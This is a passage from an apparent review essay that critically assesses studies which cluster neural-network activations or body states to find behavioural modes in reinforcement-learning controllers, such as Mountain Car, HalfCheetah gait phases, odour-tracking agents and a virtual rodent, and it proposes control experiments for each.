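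Evidence from other data suggests that the rearrangement could either split continuous regions or blur separate groups together. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection via Channelwise Feature Aggregation in Neural Network-Based Receivers* (2025), researchers clustered the activations of a neural network that decodes radio signals and got 139 clusters without UMAP and 1,176 with it. The 139 were easier to interpret, and the researchers suspect that UMAP tore continuous regions apart. In *Dimension Reduction with Locally Adjusted Graphs* (2024), PaCMAP, t-SNE and UMAP all made the opposite error on images of the ten handwritten digits, blurring the boundaries between groups that are separate in the original data. Getting more clusters after an embedding therefore does not in itself show that the clustering is better.

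### Two corrected starts

Remman and Lekkas then examined the region where the car has just enough energy, or just too little, to reach the goal directly. They picked two runs in which they thought the policy had misunderstood the task, and corrected each by hand.

One run starts at $x=-0.35$ with a velocity of 0.028 to the right. The policy accelerates right, as if to drive straight up the hill, then backs up. When the researchers forced full throttle left for the first time step only, the episode's reward rose from 17 to 22. The other run starts at rest at $x=-0.7$, in a cluster they describe as switching direction. Forcing full throttle right for the first three steps raised the reward from 37 to 41. Under Gymnasium's standard reward, an 80-step run to the goal would score at least 92, so these lower scores presumably include a time penalty.

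The equations of motion support both corrections. At $x=-0.35$, a car at full throttle needs a velocity of about 0.0282 to get past the stretch where gravity pulls it back harder than the engine pushes it forward. This car's velocity is 0.028, less than 1% too low, so it has to back up. From rest at $x=-0.7$, a car at full throttle to the right clears the hill comfortably, and any delay wastes time.

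So the policy did act badly in those two states, but this doesn't show that clustering is a good way to find its faults. Remman and Lekkas chose the region because of the physics and didn't try similar corrections in clusters that looked fine. An imperfect policy may be improvable from many starting points, so without that comparison we can't tell whether the suspicious clusters were better places to look.

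Knowing a run's cluster also isn't enough to choose a correction. A second run starts in the same cluster as the run at $x=-0.35$ and also accelerates right, but Remman and Lekkas find no fault with it. In the switching cluster, one run goes straight up the hill and another backs up first, and they claim a fault "at least" for the one that goes straight up. Forcing the same action throughout either cluster might help some runs and harm others.

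They concede that, in a task this simple, someone with domain knowledge could have found the faults just by watching the car. The calculation above needs no clusters. A task where such a calculation is impossible would test the method more fairly, but it would also be harder to confirm that a suspected fault was real.

### Bad driving or bad clustering?

Some of the 42 clusters also seem to contain mixed behaviour. Remman and Lekkas attribute the mixture in one of them to the policy, which they say behaves poorly in that region. Yet they treated mixed behaviour in the 17 clusters as evidence against clustering the raw activations. If a mixed cluster can be blamed on either the clustering or the policy, depending on which clustering one already prefers, then mixed clusters can't show that PaCMAP helped.

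There are at least two other explanations. The rule for noise may have forced unrelated segments into the cluster, which one could check by removing those segments and looking again. Or the mixture may be correct driving. At $x=-0.35$, a car with a velocity of 0.028 has to back up, while one with a velocity of 0.03 can drive straight to the goal in fewer than 50 steps. A cluster that includes both of these nearly identical states will contain both behaviours even if the policy is perfect.

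One could determine whether mixed clusters reveal faults in the policy by computing the best achievable reward from every state on a fine grid, working backwards from the goal. This is feasible because the task has only two state variables and no randomness in its motion. The policy's shortfall at each state is the best achievable reward minus the reward the policy earns from there. If mixed clusters do reveal faults, the shortfall should be larger in them than in uniform clusters at a similar distance from the energy boundary. If it isn't, the algorithm has merely grouped states that require different actions. One should also test the 17 raw clusters this way, since some of their mixtures might be policy faults too.

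Another test would be to train a network to copy an optimal policy, then cluster the network's activations in the same way. Any mixed clusters that remained could not be due to a suboptimal policy.

### From finding modes to switching them

In the same group's next study, *Deep Reinforcement Learning Behavioral Mode Switching Using Optimal Control*, Remman, Kristiansen and Lekkas (2024) tried to change a policy's mode deliberately. The policy had to set a simulated lunar lander down gently using a main engine and side thrusters. They identified modes by eye on two-dimensional PaCMAP plots of the network's activations, and no longer used TRACLUS.

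Remman and colleagues looked for a failed landing and a successful one that began close together on the plot. They then used an optimiser to find engine commands that would bring the network's activations close to a chosen point from the successful run. In one case the policy never fired the main engine and crashed. With the intervention, the lander landed safely and the reward rose from −115 to +241. In another case the policy hovered without landing, cycling through four regions of the plot that they call four modes, and the intervention raised the reward from −58 to +228. Steering successful runs towards the failed ones lowered the reward from +245 to −116 and from +233 to −79.

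These effects are much larger than in Mountain Car, but they don't establish that the policy has separate modes. The optimiser can change the activations only by moving the lander. In the crash case, it fired the main engine to slow the descent and a side engine to reduce the tilt, and a slower, more upright lander is easier to land whatever the activations are. One would have to compare this optimiser with one that aimed for the same height, speed and angle without using the activations. If the second worked equally well, there would be no evidence that the intervention had changed the rule the policy follows rather than just the policy's situation.

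The group has since worked on other kinds of explanation. In *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations for Machine Learning-Controlled Mobile Robots using 2D LiDAR*, Remman and Lekkas (2025) generate artificial laser scans that show how a robot's surroundings would have to differ for its controller to choose a different action. Remman's staff page at the Norwegian university NTNU lists a 2026 follow-up on such explanations but no further work on trajectory clustering. The Mountain Car study isn't listed either, and seems to have remained a preprint.

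## HalfCheetah: gait phases found in state sequences

Yasui and colleagues grouped the positions and velocities of the body that the network controls, whereas the researchers in the Mountain Car and lunar lander studies grouped a network's activations. Running is a repeating motion, and biomechanics divides each stride into phases such as stance, when a foot supports the body, and swing, when it moves to its next contact. Yasui and colleagues hypothesised that a network trained to run might also represent phases that people can interpret.

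Their test case, HalfCheetah, is a two-dimensional simulated runner with a torso, a front leg and a back leg. At each step the policy receives 17 numbers: the height and pitch of the torso, six joint angles and nine velocities. It returns six torques, one for each thigh, shin and foot. The reward is forward speed minus a small penalty for large torques. According to the environment's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Half Cheetah*, each control step lasts five simulation frames of 0.01 seconds, or 0.05 seconds, so a standard episode of 1,000 steps is 50 seconds of running.

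The researchers trained one policy with TD3, an algorithm that produces deterministic policies. The policy also has no memory, so the same observation always leads to the same torques.

### Ten clusters and a fork

They recorded five episodes, which gave 5,000 states, embedded the states with UMAP and grouped them with Ward's method. They tried every number of clusters from 2 to 20 and kept the one with the lowest transition entropy, which was ten. If $p_{ij}$ is the share of steps in cluster $i$ that lead to cluster $j$ at the next step, the entropy of cluster $i$ is

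$$H_i = -\sum_j p_{ij} \ln p_{ij}.$$

The entropy $H_i$ is 0 if the same cluster always comes next. With ten clusters, it can reach $\ln 10$, about 2.30 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), if all ten are equally likely. The quantity $e^{H_i}$ can be read as an effective number of successors.

The published transition counts are enough to work this out. From cluster 5, the runner moved to cluster 0 on 276 occasions, to cluster 6 on 244, to cluster 1 on 22 and to cluster 2 once, and it stayed in cluster 5 twice. Dividing by the total of 545 gives

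$$H_5 = -(0.506\ln 0.506 + 0.448\ln 0.448 + 0.040\ln 0.040 + 0.004\ln 0.004 + 0.002\ln 0.002) \approx 0.87,$$

or about 2.4 effective successors. From cluster 1, the runner moved to cluster 2 on 610 of 621 occasions, so $H_1$ is only about 0.11, or 1.1 effective successors.

The same counts give the average dwell time in each cluster, $1/(1-p_{ii})$. Yasui and colleagues describe the postures in the table from rendered images.

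| Cluster | Posture | Usual next cluster | Entropy (nats) | Mean dwell (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | In the air, limbs extended | 1 (74%) | 0.80 | 1.22 |
| 1 | Front leg lands | 2 (98%) | 0.11 | 1.01 |
| 2 | Back leg pulls in | 3 (95%) | 0.26 | 1.03 |
| 3 | Back leg still pulling in | 4 (98%) | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 4 | Body leans back | 5 (87%) | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 5 | Rises into the air | 0 (51%) or 6 (45%) | 0.87 | 1.00 |
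| 6 | In the air, leaning further back | 7 (79%) | 0.58 | 1.00 |
| 7 | Lands on back leg or both legs | 8 (over 99%) | 0.03 | 1.00 |
| 8 | Rises again | 9 (92%) | 0.28 | 1.08 |
| 9 | Still rising | 0 (76%) | 0.71 | 1.18 |

The most common moves between clusters form two cycles. The short one runs through clusters 0 to 5 and back to 0. The long one continues from 5 through clusters 6 to 9 before returning to 0. The dwell times add up to about 6.3 steps (0.31 seconds) for a short stride and about 10.5 steps (0.53 seconds) for a long one.

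### A position in the stride

The runner stays in each cluster for an average of 1.0 to 1.2 time steps, or 0.05 to 0.06 seconds. Each cluster is close to a single frame of the stride and marks a phase, which is a position within a repeating movement. A controller can pass through many phases while following one rule.

Orderly transitions don't change this, because any steadily repeating movement produces them, even without a controller. Suppose a camera photographs a turning wheel ten times per turn, at the same ten angles each time. If we sort the pictures into five clusters of two neighbouring angles each, the next picture is equally likely to fall in the same cluster or the next one, so the entropy is $\ln 2$, or about 0.69. If we sort them into ten clusters, each picture determines the next one, so the entropy is 0. Minimising entropy picks ten clusters because the camera took ten pictures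 per turn.

The long HalfCheetah stride lasts about ten and a half steps, and the procedure chose ten clusters. That may be a coincidence, but it would be easy to check by recording the same runs at every 0.01-second frame, or keeping only every other step, and repeating the analysis. If the number of clusters changes with the sampling rate, it isn't a property of the policy.

*Visualizing Latent Phase Structures in Locomotion Policies* (2026), a follow-up that applies the method to two more simulated bodies, describes each HalfCheetah phase as about one step long. It also notes that transitions from a cluster to itself can lower the entropy. If HalfCheetah left a cluster only once in a hundred steps, always for the same neighbour, that cluster's entropy would be 0.056, about half that of cluster 1. The measure can therefore favour a few clusters with long stays as well as many single-step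 clusters, depending on how fast the body moves relative to the sampling.

The follow-up replaces entropy with a criterion that discounts self-transitions. On HalfCheetah, with the same features, this change raised the score on the new criterion only from 0.775 to 0.776, presumably because there were hardly any self-transitions to discount. The two-legged Walker2D stays in its clusters for longer, and the full new method found more than twice as many phases in its main cycle as the old method did. On HalfCheetah, the old method did not always return ten clusters. It averaged 8.0 ± 1.8 over ten seeds, though it is unclear from the study whether the seeds were for the training or the clustering.

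The researchers also clustered each state together with the action, the next state and the next action, which made the transitions more regular. But the policy is deterministic, and the documentation lists randomness only in HalfCheetah's starting position and velocity, so the current state already determines the added features. They change which states count as close together but don't add information about how the network computes its actions.

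### Short strides and long strides

The two cycles are better candidates for modes than the ten clusters, since each lasts a whole stride and could persist over many. The transition table doesn't show whether they do, because it counts only pairs of neighbouring steps and would be roughly the same for three possible orders of strides. The runner might make short strides for half an episode and long ones for the other half, which would look like two gaits. It might alternate between them, which would be one gait with two unequal bounds, repeating about every 0.84 seconds. Or the order might be irregular.

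If each stride had a 0.47 probability of being long (244 out of 520), regardless of the one before, a run of long strides would last 1.9 strides on average, or about a second. A "long-stride mode" that short would be of little use to an observer. One could test whether strides are independent in this way by marking each stride in the recordings as short or long and counting how often a long stride follows another long one.

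Yasui and colleagues suggest that clusters 6 to 9 occur when the runner fails to get from cluster 5 back to cluster 0, which would make the long cycle a kind of recovery. But the long cycle occurs on nearly half of all strides, so it could also be this policy's normal way of running. Comparing forward speed in the two kinds of stride would help distinguish these explanations.

The cycles are also hard to treat as modes because both pass through clusters 0 to 5. A policy without memory can't follow one rule there on short strides and another on long ones unless the body's state already differs. The long cycle differs by also passing through clusters 6 to 9, but only for about 0.2 seconds.

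### What decides the branch

To describe the rule within each phase, Yasui and colleagues fitted explainable boosting machines, models that predict a torque by adding up a separate curve for each input:

$$\hat a = \beta_0 + \sum_i f_i(s_i).$$

The models show how much each input contributes. In cluster 0, where the runner is in the air, the torso's height and vertical velocity and the thigh angles matter most. In cluster 1, where the front leg lands, the angle of the front thigh matters more, and most of the control goes to the front foot. The models' $R^2$, the share of variation in the torques that they reproduce, ranged from 0.61 in cluster 1 to 0.90 in cluster 5. The researchers attribute the low value in cluster 1 to the sudden forces of landing, which smooth curves can't fit.

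They conclude that relatively simple rules hold within each phase. A single rule for the whole stride could give the same result, because a curved function has different slopes in different places. If a torque were simply $s^2$, a model fitted near $s=1$ would have a slope of 2, and one fitted near $s=3$ would have a slope of 6. A fair comparison would fit one additive model to all 5,000 states, and ten models to ten arbitrary slices of the data. If either did about as well as the models fitted to the phases, the phases would add little to the explanation.

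Cluster 5 can lead to either cluster 0 or cluster 6, so Yasui and colleagues fitted separate models to the states that led to each. The two models looked similar, except that the torso's pitch velocity contributed much more to the torques in the states that led to cluster 6. The researchers infer that the policy switches between the two paths according to the body's rotational momentum. They add that averages over whole episodes would probably have hidden this, since pitch velocity matters so briefly. This is a good reason to analyse short stretches separately, even if they are not modes.

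The inference about switching is weaker, because the mean absolute contribution of an input depends on how much the input varies as well as on how the policy responds to it. Suppose the torque is half the pitch velocity in both groups. If velocities are spread evenly between −1 and 1 in one group and between −4 and 4 in the other, the mean absolute contributions are 0.25 and 1.0, although the rule is identical. A group of strides in which the body over-rotates could easily have the wider spread of velocities.

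Mechanics alone could also decide the branch. A body that leaves the ground rotating backwards will tend to keep rotating backwards and land on its back leg, however the network responds. To separate the two explanations, one could wait until the runner is in cluster 5 and about to return to cluster 0, then replace only the pitch velocity in the network's observation with a value typical of the other branch, without changing the body's actual motion. If the runner then goes to cluster 6, the network's response to the false reading changed the branch. If it still goes to cluster 0, this reading alone does not decide the branch.

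### Phases in the body or in the network

Yasui and colleagues write that the policy "internally possesses a flexible control structure". Their clusters can't establish this because they come from the body's states. Any controller that made the body run would make its legs swing, land and push off, so these phases would appear in the recordings whatever the controller's internal structure. The Atari clusters, by contrast, came from a layer of the network.

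Some much simpler controllers do make it run. Raffin, Sigaud and colleagues (2023), in *An Open-Loop Baseline for Reinforcement Learning Locomotion Tasks*, moved each joint of HalfCheetah along a sine wave,

$$q_i(t) = a_i \sin(\theta_i(t) + \varphi_i) + b_i,$$

without giving the oscillators any information about the body. A standard feedback loop at the joints turned these target positions into torques. The runner earned a return of 2,400, or 4,003 with three times the training budget, and a single frequency was sufficient. This controller repeats one formula and never detects the ground, but a researcher who clustered its states would very likely find a "landing" phase and a "take-off" phase.

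The same study reports a score of 2,195 for linear policies. A linear policy multiplies its observation by one fixed matrix, so it follows a single rule by construction. Running the whole analysis on such a policy would be an easy and informative control. If it also yields ten orderly clusters with different important inputs, then these findings are not evidence of several rules. The comparison is imperfect because neural policies can run much faster, and a fast gallop may need distinctions that a slow one doesn't. A neural policy trained with SAC, a widely used algorithm, scored 10,538 in the same tests.

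Training more networks on the same body would also help, but if every network lands and takes off in the same order, the likely cause is the body or the task. A fork that appears in only some networks would be more interesting, because they all share the same body and the difference must come from what they learned.

One can also measure directly whether a network responds differently in different phases. *Mind the Phase* (Tommaselli, Godoy and colleagues, 2026) does this for policies that control Spot, a four-legged robot. It averages the Jacobian, the matrix of how much each action changes with a small change in each input, separately over moments with at most one foot on the ground and moments with at least three. It then compares the two matrices' effective rank, roughly the number of independent directions in which the policy responds. The ranks differed by 0.11 on average in plain networks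 and by 1.36 in SimBa networks, which normalise their inputs and have shortcut connections between layers. Doubling the number of training passes over each batch of data produced a difference in the plain networks as well, but did not improve gait reward.

So the same phases of walking can accompany quite different patterns of response, depending on the network and its training. The small difference in plain networks doesn't prove that they use one rule throughout, because a policy that responded only to height in one phase and only to pitch velocity in another would have an effective rank of 1 in both.

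Comparing the matrices themselves would avoid that problem, and this is easy for networks built from ReLU units. Each unit is either off or passes its input on unchanged, so the output is a linear function of the observation while the same units stay active. *Understanding the Evolution of Linear Regions in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cohan, Rolnick and colleagues, 2022) used these activation patterns to count how often HalfCheetah policies moved from one linear function to another, and found that the policies kept returning to earlier ones because the gait is cyclic. One could take the linear function used at each step and check whether functions from the same cluster on different strides are more alike than functions from neighbouring clusters. Gradual change over the stride would suggest one smoothly varying response, while abrupt changes at a few cluster boundaries would be evidence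 for modes.

Intervening on the activations would give the most direct evidence. Rush, Heckman and colleagues (2023), in *A Population-Level Analysis of Neural Dynamics in Robust Legged Robots*, did this with a simulated four-legged robot whose network had a recurrent memory. Pushing the hidden state along its current direction of motion shifted the timing of the gait, while pushing it at right angles to that direction had almost no effect. Some less robust controllers kept the robot walking even with the memory set to zero, which suggests that their rhythm depended mainly on sensory input.

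The HalfCheetah policy has no memory to perturb. Replacing a whole hidden layer's activations with those from another state would only make the network output that state's torques, as giving it that state's observation would. A more informative test would change only the component of the activations that distinguishes the two branches at cluster 5, and compare the effect with that of an equally large change in a random direction.

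## Simulated animals: an odour tracker and a rodent

Unlike the HalfCheetah policy, a recurrent network can keep a mode in its hidden state from one moment to the next. Two groups have looked for kinds of behaviour in the activity of recurrent networks that control simulated animals. Both sorted the animal's behaviour first and then looked for the same divisions in the network, which is the reverse of the order used in the Atari and Mountain Car studies.

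### Following a smell in changing wind

In *Emergent behaviour and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking odour plumes*, Singh, van Breugel and colleagues (2023) trained networks to find the source of a smell, as flying insects do when they search for food or mates. In a flat simulated arena of 12 by 10 metres, a source releases puffs of odour that spread, thin out and drift with a wind of 0.5 metres per second. Twenty-five times a second, the agent receives the odour concentration at its location and two components of the wind it feels, relative to its heading, then chooses how sharply to turn and how fast to fly forward. The wind may stay constant, turn once by 45°, or change direction about every three seconds. An episode ends when the agent comes within 20 centimetres of the source, strays more than 2 metres from the plume, or has flown for 12 seconds.

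The agent's memory is a layer of 64 units, which change at each step according to

$$h_t = \tanh(W_h h_{t-1} + W_x x_t + b),$$

where $x_t$ holds the three inputs and training sets the matrices $W_h$ and $W_x$ and the vector $b$. A small feedforward network turns $h_t$ into an action. The researchers trained 14 of these networks from different random starting weights and tested each one from 240 starting conditions in each kind of wind. They analysed only the five that reached the source most often.

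For comparison, they also trained six kinds of network without recurrence, 14 of each. Each kind received a different number of past observation steps: 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 or 12. The recurrent networks generally did better, and their advantage was largest when the wind changed direction.

### Three modules and a clock

Singh and colleagues divide the flights into three "behaviour modules". When *tracking*, the agent meets odour at least every half second or so and moves quickly towards the source, either straight up the plume or weaving in and out of its edge. When *recovering*, it has recently lost the plume and makes large, irregular movements, mostly across the wind. When *lost*, it has smelled nothing for a second or more and flies in a regular spiral or slithers from side to side.

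Each moment's module label depends only on how long ago the agent last sensed odour, not on a clustering algorithm. The researchers set the thresholds by visual inspection, separately for each network. For agent 3, "lost" begins at 1.4 seconds, so the agent is "recovering" 1.36 seconds after its last whiff and "lost" at 1.44 seconds, even if it is halfway through the same turn.

The agents fly differently under the three labels. Agent 3 turns left and right about equally while tracking, but when it is lost it turns mostly clockwise and varies its forward speed much more. A single rule mapping sensor readings to actions could produce part of this difference, because the odour input differs between tracking and the other two modules. Comparing the recovering and lost modules is a better test, since the odour reading is zero in both. If the same wind reading leads to different turns 0.8 seconds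 and 2 seconds after the last whiff, the agent's memory has changed how it responds to the wind.

Singh and colleagues came close to testing this. They sorted the agent's actions into six classes (left, straight or right, each fast or slow) and trained a classifier to predict the class. They first gave it only the current wind and odour readings, then added four quantities that depend on the past: the time since the last odour, the agent's heading relative to the ground, and two running averages of odour. The table gives the classifier's accuracy and two other measurements for each network.

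| Agent | Lost begins after | Period of the loop in the hidden state | Accuracy, current senses only | Accuracy with the four added quantities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.20 s | 0.76 s | 74% | 84% |
| 2 | 1.00 s | no clear loop | 49% | 67% |
| 3 | 1.40 s | 0.68 s | 69% | 82% |
| 4 | 1.52 s | 1.12 s | 53% | 70% |
| 5 | 1.00 s | 0.72 s | 74% | 84% |

The time since the last odour was one of the two most useful inputs in all five networks, so it probably affects how the agents respond to what they sense. But the effect could grow gradually with time, and the classifier's accuracy doesn't show whether anything changes abruptly at the thresholds.

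The names of the modules can also mislead. Tracking resembles the upwind surge of a fly that has caught a scent, but the agents did not always fly upwind while tracking. After the wind had turned by 45°, agents from all five networks tended to fly along the centreline of the existing plume, at about 45° to the new wind. Someone who took "tracking" to mean "flying upwind" would predict an agent's course correctly in a steady wind but be off by about 45° after such a turn.

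### Funnels and loops in the hidden state

The researchers reduced the 64 hidden activations with PCA and coloured each point by module. The first five to eight components captured 90% of the variance. The activity formed a funnel during tracking and a closed loop in the lost module. The researchers describe the loop as a limit cycle, a repeating path that a system returns to after a small disturbance. The recovering states formed a shapeless region between the funnel and the loop. The three regions overlapped, and this arrangement appeared in four of the five networks.

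The separation of the colours is weak evidence for modes, because the hidden state also encodes the time since the last odour. The modules are three ranges of that time, so they will appear in any memory that encodes it. Suppose one unit's activation jumps to 1 at each whiff and then decays as $e^{-t/0.5}$, with $t$ in seconds. With thresholds at 0.5 and 1.4 seconds, the activation is above 0.37 during tracking, between 0.06 and 0.37 during recovering, and below 0.06 when the agent is lost. A plot of this unit would show three separate bands of colour, even though its activation decays smoothly after each whiff.

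Swapping thresholds between networks would test whether they mark real changes in the hidden state. If agent 3's hidden state does change at around 1.4 seconds, then colouring it with agent 5's threshold of 1.0 second should put many "lost" points outside the loop. If the plot looks just as tidy, the original threshold doesn't mark a particular change in the network.

The loop is better evidence than the colours, because a fading memory would not produce a loop on its own. However, an agent flying in a spiral feels the wind from a regularly changing direction, and this repeating input could drive the loop.

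The networks without recurrence could help here too. Their 12 steps of input cover only the last half second, so their odour readings don't show whether the plume disappeared one second ago or two. If they also fly irregularly at first and then settle into a spiral, that sequence does not require a long memory of the last whiff.

### Slow to get lost

*Emergent behavior and neural dynamics in artificial agents tracking turbulent plumes* (Singh, van Breugel and colleagues, 2021), the preprint of the study, also measures how long the hidden state takes to enter the tracking and lost regimes. The main text of the journal article omits this analysis.

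The researchers first computed two centroids, or average hidden states. One, $c_{\text{home}}$, is the average over the last second of episodes in which the agent reached the source. The other, $c_{\text{out}}$, is the average over the last second of episodes in which it went out of bounds. If $D$ is the distance between the two centroids, the hidden state $h_t$ has entered a regime with centroid $c$ when

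$$\lVert h_t - c \rVert < D/2.$$

In failed episodes, Singh and colleagues timed how long the hidden state took to enter the out-of-bounds regime after the agent left the plume. In successful ones, they timed how long it took to enter the home regime after the agent re-entered the plume, ignoring brief excursions across the plume's edge. Entering the out-of-bounds regime took significantly longer in four of the five networks. They compare this with real flies, which take about twice as long to start casting across the wind after losing a scent as they do to surge upwind after finding one.

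A memory of the time since the last odour would produce this asymmetry without any separate regimes. It resets as soon as the agent smells something, but reaches a high value only after a long time without odour. The out-of-bounds centroid comes from agents that have strayed far from the plume and have usually smelled nothing for a while, so the hidden state should approach it slowly. The delay therefore adds little to the evidence from the coloured plots.

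The two times also come from different episodes. Failed flights may differ from successful ones in other ways, so measuring both times within the same flights would be fairer. The centroid of a loop lies inside the loop, not on it, so if the loop is wide compared with $D$, the hidden state could go round it repeatedly without ever counting as lost.

### Five networks out of fourteen

The researchers chose the five networks for their performance, so finding the funnel and loop in four of them doesn't show how often this kind of training produces such a structure. Across all 14 networks, the count could be anywhere from 4, if none of the other nine has the funnel and loop, to 13, if all nine do. A well-organised hidden state might be one reason why the best networks fly well, in which case it would be rarer among the rest.

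The two "four out of five" results are also less independent than they look, because agent 2 is the exception in both. It has no clear loop, and its hidden state is not slower to enter the lost regime.

Choosing the best networks makes more sense if the aim is to learn what an operator will meet in practice, since nobody would knowingly deploy a poor one. But agent 2 was also among the best, and an operator who had learned to recognise "lost" from another network's hidden state could not rely on the same sign appearing in agent 2.

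### A rat's body and four tasks

In *Deep Neuroethology of a Virtual Rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) studied a much more complicated animal, a simulated rat that they built from measurements of laboratory rats. The network controls 38 degrees of freedom and receives 64-by-64-pixel images from a camera on the head, along with signals about the joints, balance, movement and touch.

A single network learned to control a simulated rat in four tasks. In the first, the rat runs along a corridor and jumps over gaps. In the second, it collects blue orbs in a maze. The third rewards it for climbing out of a bowl-shaped hollow over hilly ground. In the fourth, called two-tap, it has to touch an orb with a forepaw and touch it again 800 ± 100 milliseconds later. The network receives no task label, so it has to infer the task from visual input.

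The network has two main parts, both recurrent. The *core* combines vision with the body signals and is trained to predict future reward. Its output goes to the *policy layers* (one to three, depending on the version), which produce the movements. Training the policy layers to choose better actions does not change the core.

### From movements to clusters

Unlike Singh and colleagues, Merel and colleagues used clustering to divide up the behaviour. They reduced the joint angles and joint positions to 15 principal components each, which gave 30 numbers for posture. They then measured how strongly each component oscillated at 25 frequencies and reduced the results to another 30 numbers for movement. They embedded the combined 60 numbers in two dimensions with t-SNE and applied watershed clustering, which treats the density of points as a landscape and draws borders between its peaks. They labelled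 the clusters by hand, with behaviours including running, jumping, climbing, spinning and rearing (standing up on the hind legs).

For the comparison with the network, they used k-means with 50 clusters instead. The clusters serve only as bins for averaging the network's activity over similar moments, so the rat doesn't need to have 50 distinct behaviours. This is a more modest use of clustering than claiming to have found modes, although a different number of bins might still change the results somewhat.

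For each bin, they computed the average activity of a layer and the average of a set of behavioural measurements. They then asked whether bins with similar activity also had similar behaviour. If $K_{ij}$ is the similarity of bins $i$ and $j$ in the layer's activity and $L_{ij}$ their similarity in behaviour, the score, called centred kernel alignment, is

$$\text{CKA} = \frac{\sum_{ij} K_{ij} L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{ij} K_{ij}^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_{ij} L_{ij}^2}},$$

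after subtracting the average over all bins from the activity and from the measurements. The score is 1 if the two patterns of similarity match up to scale and 0 if they are unrelated. A layer would score highly if, for instance, its activity was alike in running and jumping but different in spinning, and the rat's movements followed the same pattern.

### A slow core and fast policy layers

Activity in the core typically fluctuated over 1 to 10 seconds, while activity in the policy layers changed within fractions of a second. The policy layers matched fast movements (5 to 25 cycles a second) best. The core matched behaviour less closely overall, but did better on slow movements (0.3 to 5 cycles a second). In networks with three policy layers, the first was more closely related to slow movements and the last to fast ones.

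Core activity was also distinct in each of the four tasks, while policy activity overlapped between some of them, particularly where the tasks shared behaviours such as running. Fast movements also looked much the same in every task, while slow ones differed more. Merel and colleagues suggest that the core provides a context signal, which the policy layers use to select and adjust reusable movements.

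Merel and colleagues built in part of this division of labour by training the core to predict reward and the policy layers to act. They acknowledge this and treat it as a test of their methods, which recovered a structure they knew to be there. Few studies of learned controllers include such a useful test, but it shows only that the methods can distinguish a slow, reward-related part of a network from a fast, movement-related part. It does not show whether they could find two modes within a single layer, which is a harder problem.

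The policy layers produce behaviour, so it is also unsurprising that they carry information about it. Running and jumping need different joint commands, so activity close to the output has to differ between them. The core is a more promising place to look for modes. If its state in the maze task makes the policy layers respond differently to the same body position, then it sets the rule, as the definition of a mode requires.

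### Silencing units and replaying activity

The researchers also intervened in two networks that had learned two-tap. They picked units whose activity changed strongly during a characteristic movement, either a rear or a spinning jump, and held them at their average values. With 64 of the 128 units in the last policy layer held constant, the rat could no longer perform the spinning jump. When they held units in the core constant instead, the rat still jumped but sometimes missed the orb.

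This fits the idea that the core directs movements and the policy layers produce them. But holding constant half the units in the last layer before the output might disrupt almost any movement. Repeating the test with 64 randomly chosen units would show how much of the disruption is specific to the units involved in the jump.

In the opposite experiment, they recorded the average activity during a spin and replayed it in the network during two-tap. This sometimes made the rat spin, depending on its posture and what it was doing, and it worked more reliably in layers closer to the output. Replaying activity in the last layer is similar to replaying the commands to the joints, so we can learn little about modes from success there. Replaying activity in the core rarely produced a spin but occasionally produced dashes like those the rat makes when searching the maze. The core's activity may have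 shifted the rat towards a different task, but the dashes are weak evidence for this because they were sporadic.

### Later rodents

The first virtual rodent learned from reward alone and often moved in ways no rat would. *A latent control model for realistic rodent motion* (2026) describes two later systems that learned by imitation. In 2024, Aldarondo and colleagues trained a virtual rat to imitate recordings of real rats, and found that its internal representations matched activity in the motor cortex and the dorsolateral striatum, two movement-related areas of the real rats' brains. MIMIC-MJX extended this approach to other species in 2025. Neither system could generate varied behaviour without recordings to follow.

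The 2026 study introduces SCAMPER, which learned from one hour of recordings of a rat walking, rearing, grooming and sitting still. At each step, the controller turns the body's state and a short code $z_t$ into joint commands. A second network, the motion prior, learns which codes are likely given the body's current state, so sampling from it makes the simulated rat move without a goal. These movements were realistic but had little variety. Earlier work on simulated humans had the same problem. The body usually settled into one "behavioural mode" and stayed there. Here the term means a kind of behaviour, such as walking, rather than a rule for responding to inputs.

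The networks in SCAMPER have no recurrent memory, and their only input from the past is the previous action. The persistence therefore probably comes largely from the body. If a rat is in the middle of a stride, the most likely next movement is the rest of the stride. So staying in one behavioural cluster for a long time doesn't imply that the network is holding a mode in memory.

To get more variety, the researchers trained another network, the behaviour prior, to match the codes used during imitation more closely. Its average divergence from those codes was 5.88 nats, compared with 14.35 for the motion prior. It also produced more varied movement at every noise level, in 842 simulated five-second runs per level.

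For tasks with a goal, SCAMPER chooses between the two priors with an explicit switch $b_t$:

$$z_t = \begin{cases} \mu^m_t + \delta_t & \text{if } b_t = 1,\\ \mu^b_t + \text{noise} & \text{if } b_t = 0.\end{cases}$$

Here $\mu^m_t$ and $\mu^b_t$ are the average codes from the motion and behaviour priors, and $\delta_t$ is a correction that serves the goal. The rat pursues the goal when $b_t=1$ and explores when $b_t=0$. A network learns when to switch, and the switch has separate thresholds for turning on and off. With thresholds of 0.2 and −0.2, for example, an output of 0 would leave the switch unchanged. In a foraging task, only the version with both priors succeeded when the food was far from the start.

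The switch gives SCAMPER two modes in the full sense, because it can follow different rules for the same body state and scent reading, depending on $b_t$. Its walking, trotting and galloping come from separate policies, one trained for each target speed, so they are not modes of one controller.

### Labels first or clusters first

Singh's and Merel's teams started with behaviour, while the Atari and Mountain Car researchers started with the network's activations. The two approaches tend to fail in different ways.

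Starting with behaviour gives labels that people can understand and narrows the search in the network. But researchers can only find what they have labelled, and no label based on how the imaginary car drives on an empty road will separate its two braking modes. Finding a trace of a label in the network is also an easy test to pass, because a network that produces the behaviour, or stores the quantity that defines the label, will nearly always contain some trace of it.

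Starting with the network can reveal things nobody had thought to label, such as the separate cluster for the emulator bug in Breakout. But the researcher then has to interpret each cluster, and with enough clusters and game features, some clusters will seem to match a feature by chance.

In a stronger approach, one group would label behaviour without access to the network, and another would cluster the activations without seeing the labels. They would then measure how well the two divisions agree on new recordings. For the odour tracker, the agreement should be clearly better than that from cutting the time since the last odour at arbitrary points.

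SCAMPER would make a good test case for either approach, because the correct switch setting is known at every step. One could hide $b_t$, apply each method to the foraging runs, and count how often it recovers the setting. The foraging policy decides when to switch, so the two settings may tend to occur in different places. The test should therefore include moments when the rat's posture and scent reading are similar but the switch setting differs.

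## Recurrent policies: loops in memory and the case for a continuum

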